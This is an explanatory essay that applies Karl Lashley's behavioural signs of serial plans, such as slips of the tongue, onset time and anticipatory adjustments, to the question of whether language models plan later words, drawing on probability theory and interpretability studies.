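# Testing whether language models plan ahead, using Lashley's behavioural signs of serial plans

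## Lashley's argument and how a language model writes

Speech, typing and piano playing all consist of actions in a particular order. Psychologists call the question of how a brain produces that order the problem of serial order. Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard University, made the phrase famous with his paper "The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior", which he gave at a symposium in California in 1948 and published in 1951. Lashley argued that people control a sequence with a serial plan, an internal state that specifies later elements before the person produces them. Psychologists have since identified signs of such plans, including slips of the tongue and the time a person takes to begin a sequence.

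Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce sequences. They write one small piece of text at a time, each depending on the text before it, so it is not obvious whether anything inside them specifies a later word while they write an earlier one. In principle, the psychologists' signs can be used to test this. Researchers have tested language models for some of the signs in experiments similar to the original human ones, but tests for the others have only been designed. No published study appears to have applied the whole list.

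### The reflex chain

Lashley argued against the reflex chain theory, which holds that each movement in a sequence causes stimulation that triggers the next. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007), a review of Lashley's influence on the study of movement, describes the theory as the prevailing American view in the first half of the twentieth century. According to the theory, when a person says "cat", the movements for the first consonant produce sensations in the tongue and jaw that set off the vowel, and the sensations from the vowel set off the "t". On this account, nothing in the speaker specifies the "t" while they are making the first sound.

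Rosenbaum and colleagues attribute the theory to Margaret Washburn, John Watson and other behaviourists, psychologists who explained conduct through stimuli and responses. In *Movement and Mental Imagery* (1916), Washburn distinguished two systems of movements. In a successive system, each movement depends on the one before it. In a simultaneous system, the movements excite one another and occur together, like the arm and leg strokes of a practised swimmer. Speech sounds must form a successive system, since nobody can pronounce "t" and "b" at the same moment. Washburn also reported evidence that associations can reach past the neighbouring item. Toll had people learn lists in which names of mammals alternated with names of American cities. Afterwards, a mammal's name almost never reminded them of the city that came next in the list, but tended to remind them of another mammal. Washburn attributed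 this to older and more complex systems of association overriding new ones.

Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, extended the approach to thought, which he treated as mostly silent speech. He described the simplest kind of thinking as the "mere unwinding of vocal habits", as when someone runs through a quotation or the fact that 2 and 2 equal 4. A new problem called for trial and error, much as a maze does for a rat. He counted even planning tomorrow's business as silent language activity. Watson drew support from unpublished recordings by Lashley, a younger colleague who would turn against the chain account three decades later. Lashley had traced people's tongue movements while they whispered a sentence and again while they only thought it. The two tracings matched except in size, but the match disappeared if the person did other work in between.

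The theory explains some sequences well. Terrace, in *The Comparative Psychology of Serially Organized Behavior*, gives the example of a driver who must make seven turns to reach a hotel in a strange town: left at the post office, right at the bank, and so on. Each correct turn brings only the next landmark into view, so the driver needs just seven separate memories of the form "at this place, turn this way", and no picture of the whole route. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that every sequence, from tying a shoelace to producing a grammatical sentence, reduces to units of this kind.

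Terrace designed a task that removes the landmarks. A monkey must touch seven photographs on a screen in a fixed order. All seven are visible at once, and their positions change on every trial. A correct touch changes nothing on the screen, so nothing outside the monkey indicates which photograph comes next. Guessing without repeats would produce the whole order once in 5,040 attempts on average. Monkeys learned several such lists, and Terrace concludes that they must hold a representation of the sequence and keep track of their place in it. A chain can thus get an animal through a sequence as long as the surroundings supply a distinct cue for each step, but much of human speech has no such cues.

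### Lashley's three lines of evidence

Lashley called the planning of sequences "both the most important and also the most neglected problem in cerebral physiology" (quoted in *How language production shapes language form and comprehension*). Rosenbaum and colleagues divide his case against the chain into three lines of evidence.

One argument concerns the loss of feedback. If the sensation from each movement triggers the next movement, then blocking the sensation should halt the sequence, yet people and animals can keep moving when their sensory feedback is interrupted. Wright, in *Controlling Sequential Motor Activity*, suggests an exercise to try at home, which is to write a couple of words in joined-up script with the usual hand, then with the other hand, then with each hand while the eyes are closed. The practised hand writes quickly and fluently, while the other is slow and jerky and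 needs the eyes to guide it. Closing the eyes removes only vision and leaves the sensations from the muscles and joints that Washburn had in mind, so the exercise illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

The second argument against the chain is speed. Some sequences run too fast for feedback from one element to trigger the next, and typing and playing an instrument are the usual examples. A pianist playing twelve notes a second has about 83 milliseconds between notes, while Wright puts the delay of a feedback loop at 100 milliseconds or more. That figure applies even to a loop that stays within the nervous system, in which a copy of the outgoing command to the muscles returns as the stimulus for the next movement. Replacing bodily sensation with an internal copy is therefore not enough to save the chain explanation.

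Mistakes also suggest that speakers plan ahead. A person who means to say "a reading list" but says "a leading list" has produced the "l" of "list" one word too soon, which psychologists call an anticipation error. In a chain, nothing triggers that "l" until the speaker reaches the end of "reading", so it could not appear early. The slip makes sense if the speaker already holds the later word in some form.

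Later writers also point to the problem of repetition. Melodies use the same pitch many times, and a different note may follow it each time. *Context and meter enhance long-range planning in music performance*, a study of how musicians prepare upcoming notes, points out that theories of simple association cannot distinguish those occasions. If the only rule is "after this note, play that one", no one could learn a tune that goes from G to A in one bar and from G to E in the next.

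Feedback still matters. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a cat that either bends or straightens its leg when something presses on its paw, depending on where the leg is in the step cycle. The effect of the sensation therefore depends on the state of the nervous system. Wright says feedback fine-tunes a movement that is already under way and updates the controller about tired muscles or a heavier load than expected, which is different from choosing the next movement.

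Lashley's evidence also reveals little about how much of a sequence a plan covers. A speaker might prepare a whole sentence, or only the next two words. *Context and meter enhance long-range planning in music performance* reports that in most modern theories, people plan in increments. At any moment the performer has a few upcoming events ready, and prepares more while playing. So a person can have a plan for a sentence without knowing how it will end.

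### Why Lashley thought plans were hierarchical

Lashley also claimed that plans have levels. In a hierarchical plan, a large unit such as a clause governs smaller units such as phrases and words, which in turn govern single sounds. His best-known illustration is a sentence about a mill-wright "on my right" who "thinks it right that some conventional rite should symbolize" every man's right to write as he pleases. The sound "right" occurs six times, referring in turn to a craftsman, a direction, a proper thing, a ceremony, an entitlement and an act of writing.

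The sentence is hard to explain with a chain because the mouth makes the same movements all six times. The same movements should cause the same sensations, which should trigger the same next word. Yet six different words follow: "on", "thinks", "that", "should", "of" and "as". According to Rosenbaum and colleagues, Lashley concluded that only some overarching state could give the one sound its different roles. Terrace points to a related argument of Lashley's about words that belong together but stand far apart. In Terrace's example, a speaker says that a girl won a race, but mentions an ice cream store and the girl's blue uniform between "girl" and "won". A listener still knows that the girl won, even though "uniform" is the noun next to "won".

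This argument is weaker than it looks because it rules out only a chain in which each movement depends solely on the one before. A mechanism that used the last several words could tell "my right" from "it right" and continue correctly in each case, without a higher level or any knowledge of what was coming. This limitation matters a great deal for language models, which use far more than the last word.

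Rosenbaum and colleagues cite later evidence for hierarchy, including the way people learn lists of digits. A series such as 123, 234, 345, 456 is easy to learn, while 143, 256, 265 is hard. If people learned only links between one digit and the next, the two should be about equally difficult. But a short rule generates the easy series (start at 1, count up three digits, then start again one higher), and a computer program for it needs only two loops, one inside the other. Learners who find the rule have two levels to remember instead of a long string. Rosenbaum and colleagues also cite the effects of practice. A pianist learns single notes, then short runs of notes, then whole passages, and each new routine uses the smaller ones already learned.

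Plans can also be abstract. Lashley noticed that a person who has learned to write with one hand can write recognisably with the other, which uses different muscles. He inferred that a set of directions in space transfers between the hands. An experiment by Steven Jax and David Rosenbaum fits this. People slid a rod across a table to reach targets on a screen, and sometimes had to steer around an obstacle. On the next trial, they often still took a curved path, even though the way was clear and the target lay in a different direction. The commands to the muscles had to change with the target, so people were presumably reusing the general shape of the movement.

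Critics of this approach have objected that explaining behaviour by plans implies a little person inside the head who writes them. Rosenbaum and colleagues answer that a plan is a memory for what is to come, and is no more mysterious than a memory for what has happened.

### Six signs and who contributed them

Lashley gave three lines of evidence against the chain, though popular summaries sometimes credit him with six. Rosenbaum and colleagues list the other three as later additions. Lashley died in 1958, and the earliest work they cite for any of those three appeared in 1960.

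The first addition concerns onset time, the delay between the signal to start and the first element of the response. Onset time can grow with the length or complexity of the sequence. Rosenbaum and colleagues cite Henry and Rogers (1960), Klapp (1977), Sternberg and colleagues (1978) and Rosenbaum (1987) for this.

Another addition is that early parts of a sequence can take on features that prepare for later parts (e.g. Kent, 1983; Cohen and Rosenbaum, 2004; Van der Wel and Rosenbaum, 2007). In Wright's example, the vowel at the end of "construe" requires rounded lips, and English speakers already round their lips during the "str" before it. They do not do this in "constrict", where no rounded vowel follows. In languages that allow longer runs of consonants than English, researchers have observed lip rounding that began as many as six consonants ahead. Wright cautions that speech offers few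 other examples of this kind, so lip rounding may depend on a special mechanism.

The last addition comes from recordings of the nervous system, which can show preparation for an action well before the action occurs. Rosenbaum and colleagues cite Aldridge et al. (1993), Kennerley et al. (2004), Averbeck et al. (2005) and Ashe et al. (2006).

| Sign of a serial plan | Who contributed it | Why a simple reflex chain cannot explain it |
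|---|---|---|
| Movement continues without sensory feedback | Lashley, 1951 | The trigger for the next movement is missing |
| Some sequences run too fast for feedback | Lashley, 1951 | The next movement starts before its trigger could arrive |
| Errors reveal elements meant for later | Lashley, 1951 | A later element has no trigger yet, so it cannot intrude |
| Onset time grows with length or complexity | Henry and Rogers, 1960; Klapp, 1977; Sternberg and colleagues, 1978; Rosenbaum, 1987 | The first movement needs only its own trigger, however many follow |
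| Early elements anticipate later ones | Kent, 1983; Cohen and Rosenbaum, 2004; Van der Wel and Rosenbaum, 2007 | An early movement depends only on what came before it |
| Neural activity shows preparation for later actions | Aldridge and colleagues, 1993; Kennerley and colleagues, 2004; Averbeck and colleagues, 2005; Ashe and colleagues, 2006 | The chain holds nothing about an action until the one before it has happened |

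Sequences that continue without feedback or run at high speed are evidence against the chain, but they don't show what replaces it. Errors, early adjustments and neural preparation are more direct evidence about plans, because they show which later element is already active and so reveal some of the plan's content.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The word "cat" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and produces its output one token at a time.

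To choose the next token, the model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and a large model has dozens. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, using the vector already there and information from the vectors at earlier positions. The vector a layer produces at a given position is called a hidden state. Layers never use information from later positions, so the hidden states for the opening words of a text stay the same however the text continues.

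At the last position, the model converts the hidden state from the top layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the text so far is $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and token $i$ has the score $z_i$, then

$$P(x_{t+1} = i \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

The user or developer chooses the number $T$, called the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift probability towards the tokens with the highest scores.

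Suppose the text is "The dog chased the", and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "cat", 0.3 to "ball", and the rest to other tokens. A program can sample the next token, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities, so "ball" comes up in about three runs out of ten. Or it can use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, in this case "cat".

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters for any test of planning. Under greedy decoding, the opening text determines the whole continuation. This is not evidence of a plan, because a mechanism that represented nothing beyond the next token would also write the same thing every time. Under sampling, a random draw selects each token after the model has computed the hidden states for that step, so those states cannot contain the result of that draw or any later one. A model that samples can therefore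 be committed to a later word only to the extent that the word remains very likely across the possible draws in between.

Once the program has picked a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Each output becomes part of the next input, and in that respect a language model looks just like the reflex chain.

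A language model only partly resembles the chain, in which each movement triggers the next. The model uses the whole text so far, up to a limit that in current models can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Three of the six "right" sounds in Lashley's sentence have the same spelling, and a model would probably represent each of the three with the same token. Their hidden states would still differ because the words before them differ, so the model could continue each one correctly. Lashley believed in higher-level plans because of this sensitivity to context, but in a language model it comes from the preceding text. It therefore doesn't show whether the model also prepares for later text.

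A language model also differs from a human speaker in what it can keep to itself. Two people may say the same five words and intend different endings. Two runs of the same model on the same text have the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences, because the text determines them. Programs do store the results for earlier positions to save time, but if someone deleted the store, the model could compute it all again from the text. A serial plan in a language model must therefore be something that the model works out from the words already on the page. (Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and they may put a plan into words there. Such a plan is part of the text. Lashley's question is about plans that have not yet reached it.)

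The model acquires its abilities mainly through next-token prediction. Developers take a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $n$ tokens the training procedure makes this sum as small as it can:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

At every position, the model receives the earlier tokens from the training text, not its own guesses. If the text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the model favoured "slept" after "The cat", it still makes its next prediction from "The cat sat". Engineers call this teacher forcing. In this stage of training, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes or finish a sentence that its earlier word choice made difficult.

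Such training can encourage a model to work out something early that becomes useful only later, even though each term in the sum rewards the prediction of a single token. The prediction at position 50 draws on hidden states from positions 1 to 49, so training on an error at position 50 also adjusts how the model computes those earlier states. Experiments are needed to show whether and how often this early computation amounts to a plan.

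The people who wrote the training text had plans, and chose early words to suit later ones. A model that imitates them well will write sentences whose beginnings suit their ends, whatever its internal mechanism. Most developers also train their models further on responses that the models themselves have written, and reward the better ones. During this further training, the model continues from its own tokens, and an early word that spoils the ending can lose it the reward. A finding about a model trained only on next-token prediction may therefore not hold after the further training.

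Researchers can examine a model's hidden states directly, which gives them a rough counterpart to neural recordings. One tool often used in work on planning is the probe, a small predictor trained to read some property from hidden states, such as the word that will end the current line. A successful probe shows that the hidden states carry the information, but the model may not use it.

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model is running, to change what it writes next. If adding a vector associated with "rabbit" makes a later line end in "rabbit", the altered state had a causal effect on the ending. But a large enough vector can also make the model produce words it would never have produced without steering.

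## Deciding what would count as a plan

A language model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" may continue with "an accountant". The article suits the noun, so something inside the model may have specified "accountant" before the model wrote "an". But other mechanisms could produce the same two words, and a tester needs to identify those mechanisms before treating the words as evidence of a plan. The example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

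### Four ways to arrive at "an accountant"

The simplest mechanism is a chain, in which only the last token influences the next. A chain would choose the article based only on the word "is", so it would usually write "a", the more common article in English, whatever the job. If it did write "an", it would choose the next word based only on "an", so it could write "an apple" as easily as "an accountant".

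An uncommitted predictor uses the whole text so far but has not selected any later word. It might have learned that "an" often follows descriptions of financial work. Once "an" is in the text, the predictor uses it to give "accountant" a high probability. At each step it needs only the right probabilities for the next token.

The model's hidden states may also happen to help with later tokens. To choose between "a" and "an", the model may work out that the sentence is about accountancy, and this information is still available when it reaches the noun. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the features most useful for the present token are also the most useful for later ones, so the model helps its later predictions without computing anything specifically for them. They contrast breadcrumbs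 with pre-caching, in which the model computes something irrelevant to the current token because it is likely to help with a later one.

Finally, the model may be a planner, meaning that it represents "accountant" before it writes the article, and this representation causes it to write "an". Pre-caching alone would not count as planning in this sense, because a model could prepare for a later word without changing the words in between.

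*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, switches between planning and improvising while it writes computer code, sometimes from one token to the next. A test result therefore applies to a model on a particular task.

### Forward and backward planning

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) divide planning into two parts, as do Hanna and Ameisen. In forward planning, a model forms an early internal representation that causes a particular word or concept to appear later. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose words that lead up to the later word or concept.

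The two papers differ in the details. For Maar and colleagues, the early representation need only encode a property of the later word, such as the sound it must rhyme with. They call planning successful if the representation causally affects the later word and if the words in between make that word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen require the representation to cause a specific token or concept. If the input has $n$ tokens, the planned token must appear at position $n+k$ with $k > 1$, so that the model produces at least one other token before it.

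Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between the two parts with a model that is given "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". By the time the model has processed "Texas", a hidden state may already represent Austin. If researchers remove that representation and the model no longer writes "Austin", they have shown forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the Austin representation probably doesn't affect that word, in which case there is no backward planning.

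Requiring that a representation cause the later word also excludes some cases that look like planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers from the hidden states, yet the task requires no planning. Earlier studies often treated a successful probe as evidence of a plan, but this example shows that a successful probe is not enough.

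Nainani and colleagues combine the two parts in a single test. They look for a component of the hidden states that promotes a later word, and weaken that component at an early position. They call the result planning only if the next token changes, at least one token leading up to the later word changes, and the later word disappears. If weakening the component has an effect only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation. They leave some cases undecided. If the later word is already in the prompt, the model may be attending to it there. If the weakened model writes nonsense, the word's disappearance is only weak evidence of planning.

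A sceptic could object that "an accountant" is a single unit for the model, as "New York" might be, so writing "an" would only begin the unit and require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer that they also found planning in a task where a stored unit is much less plausible. The model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to write "is" because the next token is "1". This reply is reasonable, but in both tasks the model prepares for a word only one token further on, which doesn't imply that it can prepare the end of a sentence.

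### Commitment

A model has committed when it has settled on one later word rather than keeping several possible continuations open. Neither part of the definition above requires commitment. Nainani and colleagues describe earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in which representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began a line of verse that could end with either. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". The model seems to have prepared for both endings without fully committing to one.

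Noci, Bachmann and colleagues use "commit" in another sense in *Thinking into the Future*. They write that next-token generation forces a model to commit to a single choice at every step, meaning the token it is currently writing. Every language model makes that kind of choice, so it cannot show that a model has already chosen a later word.

Commitment to a later word is a matter of degree, and it can grow as the text gets longer. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Llama model and a Qwen model generated random samples. The researchers predicted later tokens from the hidden states and measured the share of the variation they could explain. The predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead, but as the models' own output accumulated, the share rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. The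 researchers interpret the rise as the models increasingly keeping to a plan that they infer from their own output. However, the share could also rise for a model with no commitment to later words, because a longer text contains more information about how it will continue.

### Why Lashley's argument does not carry over

Lashley's refutation of the reflex chain might seem to settle the matter in favour of planning, but it rules out only one of the four hypotheses. In the terms of the previous section, a chain is a model for which

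$$P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The left side is the probability of the next token given everything before it, and the right side is its probability given only the last token. The two are equal for a chain because its next token depends only on the last one. A language model can also use earlier tokens, so it can continue each "right" in Lashley's sentence differently without a plan.

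Lashley's other arguments don't transfer well to language models either. Speed is irrelevant because a model starts on each token only after the previous one is in the text. Cutting off feedback also has a different effect. A person who loses sensation in a limb still remembers what they were doing, but a language model's text serves as both its feedback and its memory, so removing it would leave a planner and an uncommitted predictor equally unable to continue the sequence. Slips in which a later word appears too soon would count against a chain, but an uncommitted predictor could also make them if the text so far made that word likely.

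A poet who rhymes with a word in the previous line has presumably kept its sound in mind, but a language model can look back at the word itself, which is still in its input. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that most of the open models it examined, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, rely on the last word of the first line throughout the second line, even though their hidden states at the line break contain information that could serve as a plan.

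### Any text can be written one token at a time

Some texts seem impossible to write without a plan. In a detective story, for example, the clues in the first chapter must point to a culprit who is exposed in the last. But as a matter of probability, there is no such text. The chain rule, a basic identity of probability theory (it has nothing to do with reflex chains), states that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

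The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. To see why, take a text of three tokens. Each conditional probability is a ratio. The numerator is the probability that a text begins with the tokens up to and including the new one, and the denominator is the probability that it begins with the tokens before that. The product is then

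$$P(x_1) \times \frac{P(x_1, x_2)}{P(x_1)} \times \frac{P(x_1, x_2, x_3)}{P(x_1, x_2)} = P(x_1, x_2, x_3),$$

because everything else cancels. The same happens at any length.

However elaborately an author plans, their habits define a probability for every possible text. Those probabilities determine how likely each next token is after each possible beginning. A machine that samples from these next-token probabilities will write the same texts as the author, at the same rates. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

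Training can bring a model close to this ideal. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that if developers minimise the next-token loss of a recurrent network of suitable size, no tester of limited size that examines a stretch of $k$ tokens can reliably distinguish the network's writing from the training text. To any such tester, the network's writing will therefore look as planned as the training text. The proof is about recurrent networks, which are an older design than the one behind today's chatbots.

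### Choosing the article first or the noun first

A small example shows how two different procedures can match exactly. Suppose only four nouns can complete the sentence about financial records, with these invented probabilities: "accountant" 0.45, "auditor" 0.15, "bookkeeper" 0.25 and "clerk" 0.15. The noun comes directly after the article.

An uncommitted predictor chooses the article before the noun. The nouns that need "an" have a total probability of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so it writes "an" 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time. It then picks a matching noun. After "an", the probability of "accountant" is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 and that of "auditor" is 0.25. After "a", the probability of "bookkeeper" is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 and that of "clerk" is 0.375.

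A second writer chooses the noun first, drawing one of the four at random with the probabilities above. It stores the noun, writes the matching article, and then writes the noun.

| Phrase | Article first | Noun first |
|---|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| an auditor | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| a bookkeeper | 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a clerk | 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

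In a thousand runs, each writer produces about 450 accountants, 150 auditors, 250 bookkeepers and 150 clerks, always with the correct article. One of them was committed to the noun before it wrote the article and the other was not, and no amount of sampled text can reveal which is which. (The match depends on sampling at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the first writer produces "an" 69% of the time, and the second, if it applies the temperature to the nouns, 73%.)

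For a language model, though, a tester knows something about the mechanism as well as the text. The second writer needs to make a random choice in private and store the result. A standard language model cannot do this because it is deterministic until the program samples a token, as Gabriel Wu (2023) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Autoregressive Models*. If it had settled on "accountant" before the article, it would give "an" a probability near 1 every time. A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.60 is therefore not committed to one of the four nouns at that point.

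A probability near 1 for "an" does not show that a model has planned a particular noun. The model may have already selected "accountant", or "accountant" and "auditor" may be the only likely nouns, with neither yet selected. The model may also have learned which article to write in such sentences without representing any noun.

### What the chain rule leaves out

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but working them out may take enormous computation. Finding the probability that a line of verse will end in "love" is much harder than adding up the probabilities of four nouns, because there are so many ways to reach the last word. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) puts the number of sequences to add up at roughly $V^T$, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a text of $T$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten places to fill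 before "love", that is about $10^{47}$ sequences.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rhyme and metre, but notes that exact calculation is practical for a model in which each word depends only on the one before. Lashley dismissed this mechanism as too simple for speech.

Remembering a choice can take far less computation than adding up all the alternatives. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) compares token-by-token writers that have some private memory with writers that have only the text. It proves that a writer without memory can closely imitate one with $k$ bits of memory, but may have to be larger by a factor of about $2^k$. The noun-first writer needs two bits to remember one of four nouns, so the factor is only four, but with 20 bits it would be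 about a million.

Gabriel Wu gives a case in which this would take too much computation. Someone asks for the product of two large random primes, followed by the primes themselves. A writer with private memory can pick the primes, multiply them, write the product and then copy out the primes. If the writer has only its own text to work from, it must factor the product, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers. Wu argues that detective stories pose the same problem. The author normally chooses the culprit first and invents clues to fit, while a language model has to write the clues with no private record of who did it.

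The difficulty of a task can make some mechanisms more plausible than others. No model can add up $10^{47}$ possible lines of verse, so one that rhymes well must be using a shortcut. It could represent a few good rhyme words in advance, and it wouldn't need private memory to do this, since it can work out the same candidates again from the first line at every step. But it could also write most of the line without considering the rhyme and look for one near the end, so good verse alone is weak evidence of backward planning.

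The chain rule also does not guarantee that training finds the right probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which several paths lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. The model sees a list of all the connections and must write out the correct path from the start. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires looking ahead to see where each path ends. After that, each point has just one onward connection. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier steps during training, so it can predict most of the answer by following one connection at a time, and it gets little help in learning the first step. The models they trained this way failed, even though the task is easy to solve by tracing the path backwards from the goal.

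They also warn against confusing a missing plan with poor execution. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has a more than 85% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, even if it has learned what a good plan requires. So a line that goes wrong doesn't show that the model never prepared its ending.

### Is weighing the options already planning?

The predictor that wrote "an" 60% of the time had to take the possible nouns into account somehow, and one could call that planning. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, provide mathematical support for this view. They show that every model that scores whole texts corresponds to exactly one model that scores next tokens, and that both give every text the same probability. If $s$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next token that doesn't end the text,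 the token's score is

$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + \log \sum_{y'} e^{q(s + y,\, y')}.$$

The first term is the token's immediate score. The second combines the scores of every token $y'$ that could follow, and each of those scores includes what could come after it. In the example, let the immediate score of each article be zero and the score of each noun be the logarithm of its probability. The score of "an" is then $\log(0.45 + 0.15) = \log 0.60$. A correct next-token score therefore summarises the possible continuations, and Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token models can look ahead if they learn the right scores.

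However, this counts every accurate predictor as a planner, even a machine that had memorised "write 'an' 60% of the time after this sentence" and represented no noun. Blondel and colleagues show what the scores must be, but a network can compute the same scores in many ways.

A stricter view is that planning requires commitment. Someone who is still choosing between two restaurants has not yet planned where to eat. Nainani and colleagues similarly introduce planning as deciding on a rhyming word in advance. This view distinguishes the noun-first writer from the article-first one, unlike the looser view. But it may be too strict. People often begin a sentence before they know how it will end, and a model that prepares a line for either "rabbit" or "habit" is doing more than predicting the next word.

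The two-part definition is a workable compromise. Suppose a model represents "accountant" and "clerk" at the same time, and the first representation pushes it towards "an" while the second pushes it towards "a". The model is planning, because each representation affects both a later noun and the word before it, even though the model has not committed to either noun. A machine that memorised the 60% is not planning. Hanna and Ameisen found representations of this kind for words such as "accountant" in Qwen-3 models. Testers can measure commitment separately, by checking how much one later word dominates the alternatives before the text rules them out.

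### What each hypothesis predicts

Under this definition, an uncommitted predictor counts as a planner if it computes its probabilities by representing particular nouns. The table below therefore uses "uncommitted predictor" only for a model that computes them without such representations. Such a model can still write the same text as a planner, so tests of the text alone are better at ruling out a chain than at distinguishing an uncommitted predictor from a planner. The predictions about errors and altered output depend on further assumptions about how a plan would affect the model's writing. Changing the hidden states produces the clearest differences.

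| Sign | Chain | Uncommitted predictor | States that happen to help later tokens | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence continues when output is changed or withheld | Only the last token matters | Later words follow from whatever text remains | Same as the uncommitted predictor | The planned word tends to survive if the text that suggested it remains |
| Sequence runs too fast for feedback | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
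| Later words appear too early | Only by chance | When the text already makes them likely | Same as the uncommitted predictor | More often for planned words than for equally likely unplanned ones |
| Onset time grows with length or complexity | No | No | No | Yes, if the model can vary how much it computes before it starts |
| Early words suit later ones | Only by chance | Yes, if its probabilities are accurate | Yes, if its probabilities are accurate | Yes |
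| Hidden states show preparation | No information beyond the last token | No representation of a particular later word is needed | A probe may find the later word, but changing that information leaves the words in between as they were | Changing the representation alters the later word and the words that prepare for it |

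## Tests based on errors

A person who says "moot and mouth" instead of "foot and mouth" has made an anticipation error. "Foot and fouth" is a perseveration error, because the speaker repeats an earlier sound where a later one belongs. In an exchange, two elements trade places, as in "put the table on the plate". Lashley treated slips as evidence for plans, and later psychologists counted them to learn how the plans work. Researchers could count the same kinds of errors in text written by language models. No published study appears to have done this to test for planning, so the test below is a proposal. Several recent experiments on memory and copying show which problems it would face.

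### Slips in speech and typing

Griffin (2024) points out in *Language Production* that the idea behind the sentence "Bees are stinging a man" has no word order. The speaker has to put the bees, the stinging and the man in sequence, and exchanges, errors in which two words swap places, give some evidence of how. The psycholinguist Merrill Garrett reported in 1975 that exchanged words usually share a grammatical class, so nouns swap with nouns and verbs with verbs. In "put the table on the plate", two nouns have swapped across the words "on the". Links between neighbouring words don't explain this swap. It makes sense if the speaker had both nouns ready, along with a sentence frame that had places for nouns, and put each noun in the other's place.

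Slips of single sounds follow similar rules. Vousden and Maylor (2006), in *Speech Errors Across the Lifespan*, note that a misplaced sound almost always keeps its position within the syllable and usually comes from a nearby word. In "moot and mouth", for example, the "m" at the start of "mouth" has also landed at the start of the first word.

Typing leaves an exact record of every error. In 1964, Peter MacNeilage analysed 623 typing errors for clues to how typists order their keystrokes. But a typist who hits "r" instead of "t" may have missed, since the keys are next to each other, and such a miss would not be evidence of how keystrokes are ordered. Language models don't press keys, so their errors can't have this cause.

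Psychologists summarise a set of slips with the anticipatory proportion, A/(A+P), where A is the number of anticipations and P the number of perseverations. Vousden and Maylor give 0.75 for a collection of ordinary speakers' spontaneous slips and 0.32 for one speaker with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage.

The proportion of errors that are anticipations also rises with practice. Gary Dell, Lisa Burger and William Svec (1997) had people repeat tongue twisters many times. At first the speakers made many errors, and a large share were perseverations. With practice they made fewer errors, and most of those were anticipations. Vousden and Maylor also used tongue twisters, such as "five frantic fat frogs", with children and adults. The participants studied each phrase for five seconds and then repeated it from memory to a beat.

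| Speakers | Errors per 100 words | A/(A+P) |
|---|---|---|
| 8- and 9-year-olds | 18.9 | 0.42 |
| 11-year-olds | 8.0 | 0.45 |
| Adults | 4.4 | 0.61 |
| Adults in a second experiment, slow beat | 3.9 | 0.53 |
| Adults in a second experiment, fast beat | 5.7 | 0.35 |

Adults speaking to the fast beat scored about as low as the speaker with aphasia, yet they had just memorised the phrase and presumably had a plan for all four words. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a plan.

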